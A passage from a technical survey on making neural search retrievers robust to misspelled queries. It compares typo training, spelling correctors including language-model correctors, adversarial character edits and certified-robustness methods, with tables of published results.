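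CAPOT lowered accuracy on correctly spelled queries by 2.5%, whereas retraining with misspelled queries did not reduce it. Since at least four out of five web queries contain no error, a loss of that size could cancel out much of the gain on misspelled ones. Campos and colleagues suggest running several query encoders on the same index, each adapted to a particular kind of alteration. If the search engine could detect which queries were likely to contain a typo, it could send only those to an encoder adapted to typos.

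They also tried aligning clean and altered queries before the search training, using 100 million examples made from 10 million queries. On queries with typos, judged by the first 20 results, this did worse than no alignment on all three datasets. They suspect the later training on clean queries undid the alignment. ToRoDer avoids that risk by including typos in every later round. But training on clean queries does not always undo what a model learned earlier, since ToCoTR without self-teaching had no typos in its search training and still scored 0.273 on misspelled queries. A comparable T5 retriever without the correction exercise scored 0.185, though some of the gap comes from the more difficult wrong answers used to train ToCoTR.

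### Real misspellings and other kinds of error

Nearly all the scores above come from tests that use the same typo generators as training, so they measure only how well a model handles the kinds of errors it was trained on. Liu and colleagues define a retriever as δ-robust if its scores on the original test set and a new one differ by no more than δ. By that definition, a robustness figure applies to one set of altered queries and may not hold for another.

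DL-typo, with its 60 misspellings from real users, gives some idea of the difference. These drop rates follow from the scores of Tasawong and colleagues, in MRR@10 for MS MARCO and nDCG@10 for DL-typo:

| Retriever and training | Generated typos, MS MARCO | Real typos, DL-typo |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, clean queries only | 57% | 60% |
| BERT, dual self-teaching | 23% | 36% |
| CharacterBERT, clean queries only | 50% | 58% |
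| CharacterBERT, dual self-teaching | 13% | 21% |

Before typo training, real and generated typos harm BERT's results about equally. Dual self-teaching removes 60% of the harm from generated typos but only 40% of the harm from real ones, so part of what the model learns seems specific to the typo generators. Even CharacterBERT, which does better than BERT, has its score fall from 0.673 to 0.529 on real misspellings.

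The choice of misspelled words may explain part of this difference. Generators pick words at random, while people often misspell names and other words they seldom write, and retrievers handle typos in rare words less well. The type of edit can hardly explain it, because DL-typo contains the same insertions, deletions, substitutions and swaps that the generators produce. The difference could also be partly chance, since DL-typo has only 60 queries. That is also too few to interpret smaller differences, such as BERT scoring slightly higher on DL-typo when trained with the coin flip than with self-teaching, the reverse of the order on MS MARCO.

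Zhuang and colleagues used a much larger sample of real errors from a commercial search engine, with 31,719 test queries and about six misspelled versions of each that users had typed. They conclude that training on generated typos also works for real ones. Their sample is probably easier than ordinary traffic, because it leaves out misspellings that a spell-checker failed to correct and searches in which the user clicked on no passage.

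Speech is a harder test of transfer. When someone speaks a question, the recognition software can mishear it, and the errors look quite different from typos. "Who is the owner of reading football club" can become "who is the owner of retting football club", in which every word is spelled correctly. Sidiropoulos, Vakulenko and Kanoulas (2022), in *On the Impact of Speech Recognition Errors in Passage Retrieval*, had a program read out the questions of MS MARCO and Natural Questions and another program transcribe them. On MS MARCO, about a third of the words came out wrong. They compared retrievers with different training:

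| Training | MS MARCO, clean MRR@10 | MS MARCO, transcribed | Drop rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, clean questions only | 0.287 | 0.121 | 58% |
| BERT, typos | 0.291 | 0.130 | 55% |
| CharacterBERT, self-teaching on typos | 0.325 | 0.164 | 50% |
| BERT, transcribed questions | 0.291 | 0.184 | 37% |

Training a retriever on typos also helps it handle transcribed questions, but much less than training on transcriptions does. On Natural Questions, typo training raised the share of questions with an answer in the first five results from 41.9% to 46.8%. This was a little over a third of the improvement from training on 40,000 transcribed questions, which raised the share to 54.8%. Training on only 4,000 transcribed questions raised it to 48.7%, so even a small number of examples with the right kind of error can help more than typo training.

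The same limit applied to the transcriptions. Four people with French, Greek, Indian and Russian accents read out 700 of the questions. The retriever trained on synthetic speech found an answer in the first five results for 30.0% of them, compared with 55.4% when a synthetic American voice read the same questions. Typo training still helped with the human voices, raising the share from 16.6% to 24.8%. Transcriptions of the human voices also contained about twice as many wrong words, which made the task harder, apart from the voices being unfamiliar.

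### Edits chosen to do harm

An attacker's edits also differ from the training typos because the attacker looks for the edits the model handles worst. Typo training minimises the average of L(a(q)) over random edits a, while a defence against attackers would have to minimise its maximum over all permitted edits. Zhuang and Zuccon describe self-teaching as adversarial training, a term that usually refers to minimising the maximum, but their program chooses typos at random.

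The closest thing to a targeted test is the 2022 experiment in which Sidiropoulos and Kanoulas put typos only in certain words. The drop rates in MRR@10 on MS MARCO, before and after training with the coin flip and the contrastive loss, were:

| Typos in | Clean questions only | Coin flip and contrastive loss |
|---|---|---|
| Any words | 46% | 22% |
| Words other than stopwords | 58% | 33% |
| Phrases shared with the passage | 63% | 40% |

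Training halved the damage from typos that could fall anywhere in the query, but reduced the damage from typos in the most informative phrases by only a little over a third. After training, typos in those phrases did nearly twice as much damage as typos that could fall anywhere. An attacker who also chose which letters to change would presumably do even more damage.

Halder's results are more encouraging. Training CharacterBERT to ignore typos cut the attack's success rate by about two thirds, although the agents had learned to attack a different model. Text classifiers have gained only partial protection even from training on edits chosen to mislead them. After Ebrahimi and colleagues trained a classifier on HotFlip's edits, HotFlip still succeeded on 69% of news items.

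Dual self-teaching would need only a small change to target harmful edits. It averages the divergences for its 40 misspelled copies, and it could use the largest one instead. Forty random copies would still cover only a small part of the roughly 1,600 single edits possible in a typical query, though fresh copies in each round of training would cover more. A search like Charmer's would be better at finding harmful edits, but it has to run the encoder many more times for every training query.

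## Correcting the query before the search

A search engine can correct the query before the search instead of training the retriever to tolerate misspellings. A spelling corrector replaces the words that appear misspelled and passes the result to an ordinary retriever. The index doesn't change, and the same corrector can be used with BM25, a dense retriever and a re-ranker.

### Choosing the likeliest correction

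The classic method treats the typed query as a message that a noisy channel has garbled. Pruthi and colleagues credit it to papers by Mays, Damerau and Mercer in 1991 and by Brill and Moore in 2000. The corrector lists candidates, usually known words within one or two edits of the typed text t, and picks the candidate c with the highest value of

P(c) × P(t | c)

P(c) is the probability that a user means c, which the corrector can estimate from how often c occurs in past queries. P(t | c) is the probability that a user who means c types t. By Bayes' rule, the product of P(c) and P(t | c) is proportional to the probability that a user who typed t meant c.

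Suppose somebody types "sydney wether". One deletion turns "weather" into "wether", and another turns "whether" into "wether". The query may also be correct, since a wether is a castrated ram. With invented numbers, the calculation looks like this:

| Intended query | Per billion queries | Probability of typing "wether" | Product | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sydney weather | 20,000 | 0.002 | 40 | 95% |
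| sydney whether | 10 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.2% |
| sydney wether | 2 | 0.97 | 1.9 | 5% |

In this example, people who mean "whether" make the mistake five times as often as people who mean "weather". But hardly anyone searches for "sydney whether", so the corrector chooses "weather". If it ignored "sydney" and took its word frequencies from ordinary prose, it might well choose "whether". "Weather" is still wrong for about one user in twenty, who was searching for sheep. Changing a query that was already correct is called over-correction, and it is the main risk of this approach.

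### A word recogniser in front of a classifier

Pruthi and colleagues built a corrector to protect text classifiers against deliberate misspellings. It describes each word by its first letter, its last letter and how many times each letter appears in between. Swapping letters inside a word, as in "beuatiful" for "beautiful", therefore doesn't change its description. An LSTM uses the descriptions of all the words in the sentence to predict the correct word at each position. Pruthi and colleagues trained it to restore film reviews in which they had randomly misspelled the words.

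The recogniser has a vocabulary of only 10,000 words, so it often meets words it can't identify. They tried three ways of handling these, which they call back-off strategies:

- pass the word on as typed
- replace it with a neutral word such as "a"
- use a second recogniser, trained on more reviews, with a vocabulary of about 78,000 words

The table compares them with After the Deadline, an open-source spell-checker, and with training BERT itself on misspelled reviews. The last three columns give BERT's accuracy on the film-review sentences:

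| Defence | Words wrong after correction | Sensitivity | No edit | One optimised edit | Two optimised edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 90.3% | 45.8% | 24.6% |
| Training on random edits | – | – | 90.2% | 41.0% | 15.8% |
| Training on harmful edits | – | – | 89.6% | 47.0% | 20.2% |
| After the Deadline | 11.2% | – | 89.0% | 67.0% | 55.0% |
| Recogniser, word passed on | 10.2% | 30.3% | 89.8% | 68.0% | 58.5% |
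| Recogniser, second recogniser | 6.9% | 14.7% | 89.3% | 73.0% | 67.5% |
| Recogniser, neutral word | 10.6% | 11.3% | 88.3% | 75.0% | 68.0% |

The second recogniser gets the most words right, yet the neutral word protects the classifier slightly better. Pruthi and colleagues explain this by what they call sensitivity. They apply every permitted edit of one kind to a word, run the recogniser on each result and calculate

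sensitivity = distinct inputs that reach the classifier / edits tried

averaged over many sentences. If a word has 200 possible misspellings, a sensitivity of 30.3% leaves the attacker about 60 different inputs to try, and 11.3% leaves about 23. A corrector that turns many misspellings into the same wrong word may therefore be safer than a more accurate one whose mistakes vary.

Training BERT on misspellings hardly helped. Typo training has produced large gains in search, but those gains were against random edits, not optimised ones. The recogniser also misses some edits, such as the misplaced spaces that Charmer exploited.

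Replacing an unknown word with a neutral one such as "a" would be a poor choice for search. In a test where BERT judged whether two sentences meant the same thing, this strategy lowered accuracy on unedited text from 89% to 84% because it replaced some correctly spelled names. The unknown word is often the most important one in a query. For example, "What is theraderm used for" would become "what is a used for". Passing the unknown word on is safer, especially if the retriever can use what remains of a misspelled name. In the same test, this did not reduce accuracy on unedited text, and it raised accuracy after two optimised edits from 31% to 81.5%.

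### Spell-checkers compared with a typo-trained retriever

In their 2022 paper, Zhuang and Zuccon put two spell-checkers in front of an ordinary BERT retriever and compared them with CharacterBERT trained by self-teaching, which makes it rank passages alike with and without a typo. One checker, pyspellchecker, is a free program that follows fixed rules. The other is Microsoft's commercial service from Bing, which uses machine learning, crawled web pages and records of how people search. Scores are MRR@10 for MS MARCO and nDCG@10 for DL-typo, the set of 60 real misspellings:

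| System | MS MARCO, clean | MS MARCO, misspelled | DL-typo, clean | DL-typo, misspelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, no correction | 0.325 | 0.136 | 0.722 | 0.283 |
| pyspellchecker, then BERT | 0.276 | 0.231 | 0.700 | 0.475 |
| Microsoft's checker, then BERT | 0.324 | 0.303 | 0.719 | 0.716 |
| CharacterBERT with self-teaching | 0.325 | 0.263 | 0.706 | 0.473 |

pyspellchecker recovers half of what typos cost the BERT retriever on MS MARCO, but it also "corrects" words that were right, which lowers the score on clean queries by 15%. It gains 0.095 on each misspelled query and loses 0.049 on each clean one, so it pays off only if more than a third of queries are misspelled. In web search the share is about 10–17%, and an engine with this retriever would do better with no checker at all.

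Microsoft's checker does almost no harm to clean queries and is clearly the best on misspelled ones. Its overall advantage over the self-taught retriever depends on the typos. If 15% of queries are misspelled, the average score on MS MARCO is 0.321 with Microsoft's checker and 0.316 with the self-taught retriever, a small difference. On DL-typo, the averages are 0.719 and 0.671.

The checker probably does better on real typos than on random ones because it learns from search records, which contain people's usual mistakes. DL-typo may also be easier for a checker than ordinary traffic, since it contains only misspellings that annotators could correct.

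Some later typo-trained retrievers score higher than 0.303 on misspelled MS MARCO queries, such as ToCoTR, which reaches 0.313. But ToCoTR also scores higher on clean queries, so a fair comparison would put the checker in front of an equally strong retriever.

Zhuang and Zuccon point out that Microsoft's checker is the most expensive of these methods to train and run. Any checker also adds a step before each search and another component to monitor and update, whereas CharacterBERT handles the misspelling while it encodes the query. Zhuang and Zuccon did not test a checker in front of the self-taught retriever, although the retriever could handle typos that the checker misses.

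### New words and other languages

A corrector needs an up-to-date vocabulary because new words keep appearing. *Investigating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation at the Query Level* gives the example of "agentic", a recent AI term that spell-checkers often flag as an error. Names of new products, drugs and people cause the same problem, and users search for them because they are new.

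Edit distance also works less well outside alphabetic languages. Japanese, for example, mixes several scripts. *Low-Latency Spell Correction for Japanese Music Search Queries* (2026) cites earlier work in which a distance based on romanised spellings was better than standard edit distance at finding misspellings in query logs. Using a separate corrector for each script adds delay.

In Chinese, the typical error is a real character that sounds like the right one, and only a few of the thousands of possible substitutions are plausible. *GUIDE* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a corrector that the Chinese video platform Kuaishou built around this fact. It replaces each character with a code shared by all characters that have the same pronunciation, ignoring tone. A network then learns to restore the original query from the codes. Since the codes don't distinguish between similar-sounding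 characters, the network has to select the one that best fits the query, whichever one the user typed. A second network does the same with characters that look alike, and the system keeps whichever result changes the query's probability less. Training needs only ordinary queries, without examples of corrected errors.

Yang and colleagues compared this with Qwen3-4B, a general language model with 4 billion parameters. They measured F1, which combines precision (the share of corrections that are right) with recall (the share of errors that the system fixes):

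| Corrector | QSpell 250K, F1 | KwaiSearch, F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, prompted with ten examples | 0.30 | 0.12 |
| Qwen3-4B, held to similar characters | 0.48 | 0.27 |
| GUIDE, six-layer version | 0.49 | 0.75 |

On QSpell 250K, a public set of search queries, most of the improvement comes from restricting corrections to similar characters, since the restricted Qwen3-4B does nearly as well as GUIDE. GUIDE's lead is much larger on KwaiSearch, but it had trained on 180 million texts from the same platform. Qwen3-4B prompted without the restriction had a precision of only 7% on KwaiSearch.

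Kuaishou used a fine-tuned Qwen model to correct the queries it suggests to users until GUIDE replaced it in late September 2025. The misspelling rate fell from 2.01% at the start of September to 0.40% at the start of October, and it was 0.33% in December.

GUIDE still over-corrects. It changed a rare but valid query containing "Su Yang", apparently a name, into a common phrase that sounds the same. It also can't repair missing or extra characters, because its output always has the same length as its input.

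### Large language models as correctors

Language models are trained on text that contains many names, and they can use the context of a query, which should make them good correctors. Their main weakness is that they replace unusual wording with more common wording.

Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *QE-RAG*, measured the effect on systems that retrieve documents and then answer a question. They used six sets of English questions and two language models, Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters and Qwen2 with 7 billion. The scores measure how far the words of the answer overlap with those of the expected answer, out of 100:

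| Method | All questions clean | 20% misspelled |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 41.8 | 38.0 |
| Language model corrects the question | 27.9 | 26.9 |
| Typo-trained retriever | 42.3 | 39.1 |
| Typo-trained retriever and trained corrector | 42.3 | 40.2 |

Asking the models to correct the question did far more harm than the misspellings. It lowered scores on clean questions by 14 points, which suggests that the models often changed much more than the spelling.

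The trained corrector avoids this. The system first retrieves documents for the question as typed, using a retriever trained on misspelled questions. The language model then reads the question and the documents together and writes a corrected question for a second search. Fine-tuning on 1,000 examples teaches the model to correct the question rather than answer it. With 20% of the questions misspelled, the trained retriever recovers 1.1 of the 3.8 points lost, and adding the corrector recovers another 1.1.

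With 40% of questions misspelled, the scores are 34.4 without correction and 37.5 with both methods. The published averages at this level for plain correction (31.8) and the trained retriever (35.1) are doubtful, because they would mean that plain correction works better with 40% of questions misspelled than with none, and because several rows of the Qwen2 results seem to be in the wrong place.

*Knowledge-Augmented Question Error Correction for Chinese Question Answer System with QuestionRAG* (2025) also gives the model search results before it corrects the query. The search accounts for how characters look and sound, which language models handle poorly, and the model works out the meaning.

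Another solution is to use the large language model only when a smaller one fails. In *Trigger³* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2024), one classifier detects queries with errors, and a small model, such as BART, corrects them. A second classifier decides whether the large model would do better, and a third can restore the original query. On Chinese queries from a video platform, BART alone had an F0.5 score of 73.2 out of 100, a large Qwen model alone 44.9 and the combination 75.6. F0.5 is a version of F1 that gives precision more weight. The large model handled only 3.8% of the queries, which limits the computation needed.

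The comparison puts the large model at a disadvantage, because it learned from 1,000 examples while BART had 1.4 million. The test is also a poor measure of over-correction, because 98% of its queries contained errors. One of its examples shows why restoring the original can be best. A user misspelled the name of the video game Genshin Impact in a query about its "Lantern Rite" event. The small model produced another wrong name, and the large one changed the query to "Lantern Festival", a real holiday.

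Rewriting a query more freely is even riskier. *Not All Queries Need Rewriting* (2026) used a language model to rephrase queries before a dense retriever searched with them. This lowered nDCG@10 by 9.0% on one collection, where the queries already used the right terms, and raised it by 5.1% on another. Using simple features of the query to decide when to rewrite was not reliably better than never rewriting.

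Smaller changes also did better in a live test in an online shop. *PRECISE* (2026) reports that basic translation and error correction raised the click-through rate by 5.7%, while a more elaborate rewrite raised it by 4.3%. The test doesn't separate the effect of translation from that of correction.

The strongest language models of late 2026 are far more capable than any in these tests and would probably over-correct less. But a search engine has to handle every query quickly and cheaply, which favours small specialised models, and these can be accurate. *OneQuery* (2026), which handles shopping queries in several languages, reports an F1 of 0.859 for spelling correction after training on human-labelled data, and 0.868 after adding synthetic examples.

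Letting a language model write its own search queries does not remove the problem either. Jang and colleagues measured a 13-point loss for Search-o1, which works this way.

### Attacks on the corrector

An attacker's edit has to survive the corrector and then mislead the retriever. The corrector will undo most edits, but some harmful ones remain. With Microsoft's checker, random typos lower MRR@10 by about 6%. If 6% of typos caused that whole drop by completely ruining the search, about 100 of the 1,600 or so possible single edits to a typical query would still ruin it.

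The noisy-channel formula relies on how people usually misspell words, so an attacker would choose an edit that makes a different word the more likely correction, or one that produces a valid word, which the corrector may leave alone. The corrector may also make an edit harmful that the retriever could have tolerated, by replacing a damaged name with a different, correctly spelled word. Searching for both the typed and the corrected query limits this damage but requires a second search. Homoglyphs and invisible characters need Unicode clean-up before the corrector runs, or a word that looks normal may be too many edits away from its correct spelling to be fixed.

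Attackers can also target a corrector that learns from search logs, because anyone can add to the logs. GUIDE, for example, gives frequent and recent queries more weight in training, so someone who submitted the same misspelling many times could in principle teach the system to accept it. The weight grows only with the logarithm of the number of submissions, so a thousand carry about ten times the weight of one.

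## Defences that come with a guarantee

A test against known attacks shows only how well those attacks do, and someone may later find a better one. Charmer, for example, got past word recognisers with edits that their designers had ruled out. Some defences for text classifiers therefore come with a certificate, a proof that no edit within a stated budget can change the output, whatever the attacker tries. For a classifier f, a text x and a budget of r edits, this means that

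f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ within r edits of x

The certified radius is the largest r for which the proof works. Certified accuracy is the share of test texts that the classifier labels correctly and that have a certificate for the given budget. It is a lower limit on accuracy under the worst edits, while accuracy against any particular attack is an upper limit.

A certificate is also useful after an attack. If the received text has a certified radius of two edits and the attacker made at most two, the original text lies within that radius and would have produced the same output.

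The simplest way to certify a text is to try every permitted edit. *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher, 2025) applies this method to news items from AG News, which have up to 85,686 variants one edit away. Checking all single edits took 15–29 seconds per item, and checking two edits was infeasible. Other methods avoid checking every variant individually.

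### One code for a word and its typos

*Robust Encodings* (Jones, Jia and colleagues) replaces every word with a code before the text reaches the classifier. If a word and all its typos have the same code, the classifier receives the same input for each of them, so the typos cannot change its prediction. Each code is the most frequent word in the group that shares it, so an ordinary BERT can process the encoded text.

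The difficulty is that different words share typos. "Aut" is one edit from both "at" and "aunt", so if these two words have different codes, "aut" will have the wrong code for one of them. Here are three ways to assign codes to five words:

| Word | One code for all | A code for each | Compromise |
|---|---|---|---|
| at | at | at | at |
| aunt | at | aunt | at |
| about | at | about | about |
| abrupt | at | abrupt | about |
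| abet | at | abet | about |

If all words share one code, no typo can change it, but the classifier can no longer distinguish "at" from "about". Giving each word its own code preserves all the meaning for the classifier, but many typos then change the code. In the compromise, only "abet" is at risk, because its typo "aet" is also one edit from "at", and the system gives a shared typo the code of the more frequent word, here "at".

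Jones and colleagues call the two aims stability and fidelity. They measure stability by how many codes a word's typos can reach, and fidelity by how far each word is from the average of its group, and they weight both by word frequency. Starting with 100,000 separate words, their program keeps merging groups as long as this improves a weighted sum of the two scores. By their definition, merging two words with frequencies a and b costs

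2ab / (a + b)

in fidelity. If each word makes up one in a thousand words of text, the cost is 0.001. If one of them makes up only one in a million, the cost is 0.000002. The program therefore sacrifices rare words first.

The attacker in their tests may make one edit in every word of the text, between its first and last letters. A film-review sentence then has about 10⁹⁷ variants on average. But for 66% of these sentences all the variants lead to the same sequence of codes, and for most of the rest there are few enough sequences to check them all. The results are averages over six classification tasks:

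| System | Accuracy, no edits | Against a search for harmful typos | Under every allowed typo |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 86.2% | 6.6% | – |
| BERT trained on random typos | 83.1% | 12.2% | – |
| Word recogniser, then BERT | 78.2% | 35.3% | – |
| Codes with maximum stability, then BERT | 72.7% | 70.6% | 70.0% |
| Compromise codes, then BERT | 76.1% | 73.4% | 71.3% |

The compromise codes lower BERT's accuracy on unedited text by 10 points, but no allowed typo can push accuracy below 71.3%. The word recogniser lowers it by 8 points and has no guaranteed minimum. The codes' guarantee does not cover edits outside the rules, such as a changed first letter or a space inside a word.

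### A vote over texts with characters removed

*RS-Del* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2023) provides a guarantee for any classifier without needing access to its internals. It makes many copies of the text, deletes each character of each copy with probability p, and runs the classifier on what is left of each copy. It then returns the most common label.

To see why this limits an attacker, suppose that someone substitutes r characters. Now delete the same positions from the original and the edited text. With probability p^r, the deletions remove all r changed characters, and the two remaining strings are identical, so the classifier gives them the same label. The labels can differ only in the other cases. No label's share of the vote can therefore change by more than

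1 − p^r

If p is 0.9 and the attacker changes two characters, a label's share of the vote can change by at most 1 − 0.81 = 0.19. At worst the leading label loses 0.19 and the runner-up gains 0.19, so a lead of more than 0.38 is safe. If the leader has 75% of the vote and the runner-up 20%, the attack would leave the leader with at least 56% and the runner-up with at most 39%.

Huang and colleagues prove that any mix of r insertions, deletions and substitutions can reduce the winner's share by no more than this. A swap of neighbouring letters counts as two Levenshtein edits, but it can move the vote by at most 1 − p, because removing one letter from each string is enough to make them identical, as with the "n" in "sydney" and "sydeny".

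The deletion rate also limits the radius. Even a unanimous vote gives a lead of only 1, so p^r must be greater than 0.5. A rate of 90% allows at most six edits, and protection against 100 edits requires a rate above 99%. A text of L characters has 2^L possible deletion patterns, too many to try, so the method estimates the vote from a few thousand copies, and the certificate holds only with a set level of confidence, such as 95%.

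Long inputs can tolerate such rates. Huang and colleagues tested the method on malware detection, where the inputs are sequences of bytes. Deleting 99.5% of the bytes lowered accuracy only from 98.9% to 96.5%, and the median certified radius was 137 bytes, about 0.06% of the file.

For text, *CERT-ED* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2024) extended the method to more than two labels and deleted whole words. With 80% of the words deleted, the classifier was 93.3% accurate on AG News, compared with 94.8% without deletions. The median radius was two words. Since an edit replaces a whole word, this radius covers any number of wrong letters within two words.

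Deleting single characters from news items worked much worse. When Abad Rocamora and colleagues did this at a rate of 90% with a small character-level network, accuracy fell from 74.8% to 48.2%. Only 4.6% of the items had both a correct label and a certificate for one edit. These figures probably understate how well the method can work, because it needs a network retrained on texts with deletions, and the researchers appear not to have done this.

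### Limiting a network's sensitivity to edits

Abad Rocamora and colleagues take a different approach and calculate how strongly a network can react to an edit. Let g(x) be the margin, the score of the predicted label minus the score of the closest rival. If they can find a number G such that

|g(x) − g(x′)| ≤ G × (edit distance between x and x′)

for all texts, then each edit lowers the margin by at most G, and the certified radius is g(x)/G, rounded down. With a margin of 2.6 and G equal to 1, two edits cannot change the label.

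They find G by multiplying three limits, one for each part of the network. The first is the largest change that one edit can make to the input, which depends on the length of the character vectors and the distances between them. The second is the most the convolutional layer can amplify that change. The third comes from the weights that turn the result into scores.

A normally trained network has far too large a G for this to work. On SST-2, the film-review sentences, G was between 129 and 2,850, depending on how they measured distances between vectors, and no sentence had a certificate. They therefore divide each layer's output by its limit during training, which keeps G at 1 or below. The table gives the version with the highest certified accuracy for each dataset:

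| Dataset | No edits | One edit, certified | One edit, exact | Two edits, certified | Two edits, after Charmer's attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 74.8% | 38.8% | 62.1% | 13.9% | 46.5% |
| SST-2 | 69.7% | 18.7% | 45.2% | 1.8% | 26.1% |
| IMDB reviews | 74.6% | 31.4% | 67.4% | 5.9% | 59.8% |
| Fake-News | 98.0% | 91.3% | 92.0% | 75.3% | 79.3% |

The exact figures come from trying every edit. On AG News, the network withstands any single edit for 62.1% of the items, but the method can prove this for only 38.8%. For two edits, the true figure lies between 13.9% and 46.5%. A swap such as "sydeny" counts as two edits, so the two-edit columns apply to it.

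The main advantage is speed, as a certificate takes about a hundredth of a second or less. The certificate is also certain rather than statistical. The drawback is lower accuracy on unedited text. On SST-2, the same kind of network scored 86–89% with normal training but only 63–67% with the limits in place. Always giving the more common answer would score about 56%.

The method covers only convolutional networks that read characters, and adding layers made the results worse. It does not cover transformers, the family that includes BERT and nearly all current language models, although modern search relies mostly on them. Transformers' sensitivity to input changes has no general upper limit, and a subword tokenizer can turn one character edit into several changed tokens.

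### The problem with short queries

Film reviews and news items contain far more text than a classifier needs, which is why it can lose most of the words and still find the topic. A query has little to spare. The next table applies the deletion bound to a query of 30 letters. It is a calculation, not a published result:

| Deletion rate | Letters left, on average | Lead needed against one edit | Lead needed against two edits |
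|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 15 | more than 1.00 | more than 1.50 |
| 60% | 12 | more than 0.80 | more than 1.28 |
| 80% | 6 | more than 0.40 | more than 0.72 |
| 90% | 3 | more than 0.20 | more than 0.38 |

No lead can be greater than 1, so a deletion rate of 50% never gives a certificate, and a rate of 60% gives one only against a single edit. At 90%, the necessary lead is modest, but the model must infer the user's intent from about three letters. At that rate, nearly a quarter of the copies of "sydney climate" would be empty. Deleting whole words instead does not help, since a rate of 80% would leave about one word of a six-word query.

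Adjusting the deletion rate to the length of the text does not solve this either. *AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) deletes more from long texts than from short ones. This increased the average certified radius by more than 50%, but most of the gain was on long texts. It needs a minimum deletion rate because short texts would otherwise have a radius of zero.

The sensitivity method also did worse on short texts. On AG News, the texts it certified against one edit averaged 259 characters, while those it could not certify averaged 228. On SST-2, the averages were 127 and 98. A typical search query is much shorter, at about 35 characters.

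Word codes do not have this problem, because they handle each word separately and a short query has few code sequences to check. But they lose the words that matter most in search, because fidelity puts the least weight on rare words and BM25 puts the most. "Weather" and "whether" share the typo "wether", so full stability would require one code for both. A word outside the vocabulary that is not a typo of any known word becomes a blank, so a product name like "theraderm" would probably disappear.

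### Guarantees for a ranking

A certificate for a search engine has to cover a list of results rather than one label. In *Certified Robustness to Word Substitution Ranking Attack for Neural Ranking Models*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) call a ranking certified top-K robust if no attacker can move a document from below rank K into the first K results by replacing its words with synonyms.

Their method, CertDR, makes random copies of each document in which every word may become a synonym, and ranks the document by its average score over the copies. If an attacker replaces a word, the copies draw from the new word's list of synonyms, which partly overlaps with the old one. The average score can therefore rise by at most

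1 − (the overlaps of all replaced words, multiplied together)

This is the deletion bound with the overlap in place of p. If two replaced words each have an overlap of 0.9, the bound is again 0.19. The first K results are safe if the score at rank K exceeds the score at rank K + 1 by more than the largest such bound.

Wu and colleagues tested this on 200 queries from each of two MS MARCO collections and let the attacker replace every word of a document. With BERT as the ranker, they certified the top ten results for 3.0% of queries on full documents and 9.5% on short passages. They certified the top result alone for 15.5% and 14.0%. Averaging over the copies also lowered MRR@10 on unedited documents from 0.443 to 0.364. A later method, *RobustMask* (2025), hides random words instead of replacing them, but its certificate also covers word substitutions in documents.

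Editing the query is harder to defend against, because it changes every score at once. The score at rank K may fall while the next one rises. *PAGR* (2026) gives the condition for this case. If no score changes by more than ε, the first K results stay the same as long as

score at rank K − score at rank K + 1 > 2ε

If two scores are 80.0 and 79.6, the ranking is guaranteed to stay the same only if no score moves by 0.2 or more. PAGR also notes that such a guarantee covers stability, not quality, since a stable ranking can still be wrong.

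Using this condition requires a value of ε that holds for every permitted edit to the query, and none of the methods for classifiers supplies one for a transformer. *Feature-Space Smoothing* (2026) certifies the first result when a system retrieves text for an image, but only against small numerical changes to the input, which do not include changing a letter. Wu and colleagues leave the query "free from attack" and name attacks on it as future work. Searches of research preprints in December 2026 found no certificate for character edits in queries, although they may have missed one.

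Testing all 1,600 or so single edits to a query gives an exact guarantee against one edit, but it takes too long to do while a user waits. Many queries would also fail the test. When one random typo halves a retriever's MRR@10, harmful edits clearly exist for a large share of queries, and those queries cannot be certified until the retriever becomes more robust.

Word codes might offer a guarantee for the first stage of a search. The engine would convert queries and passages to codes with maximum stability, and BM25 would use the codes to pick candidates. No allowed typo in a known word could remove a passage from the candidate list. A re-ranker would then use the original wording to distinguish "weather" from "whether", though without a guarantee about the final order. The list would have to be long because grouping so many words would let in many irrelevant passages, and only an experiment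 could show whether the list would usually include the right one.
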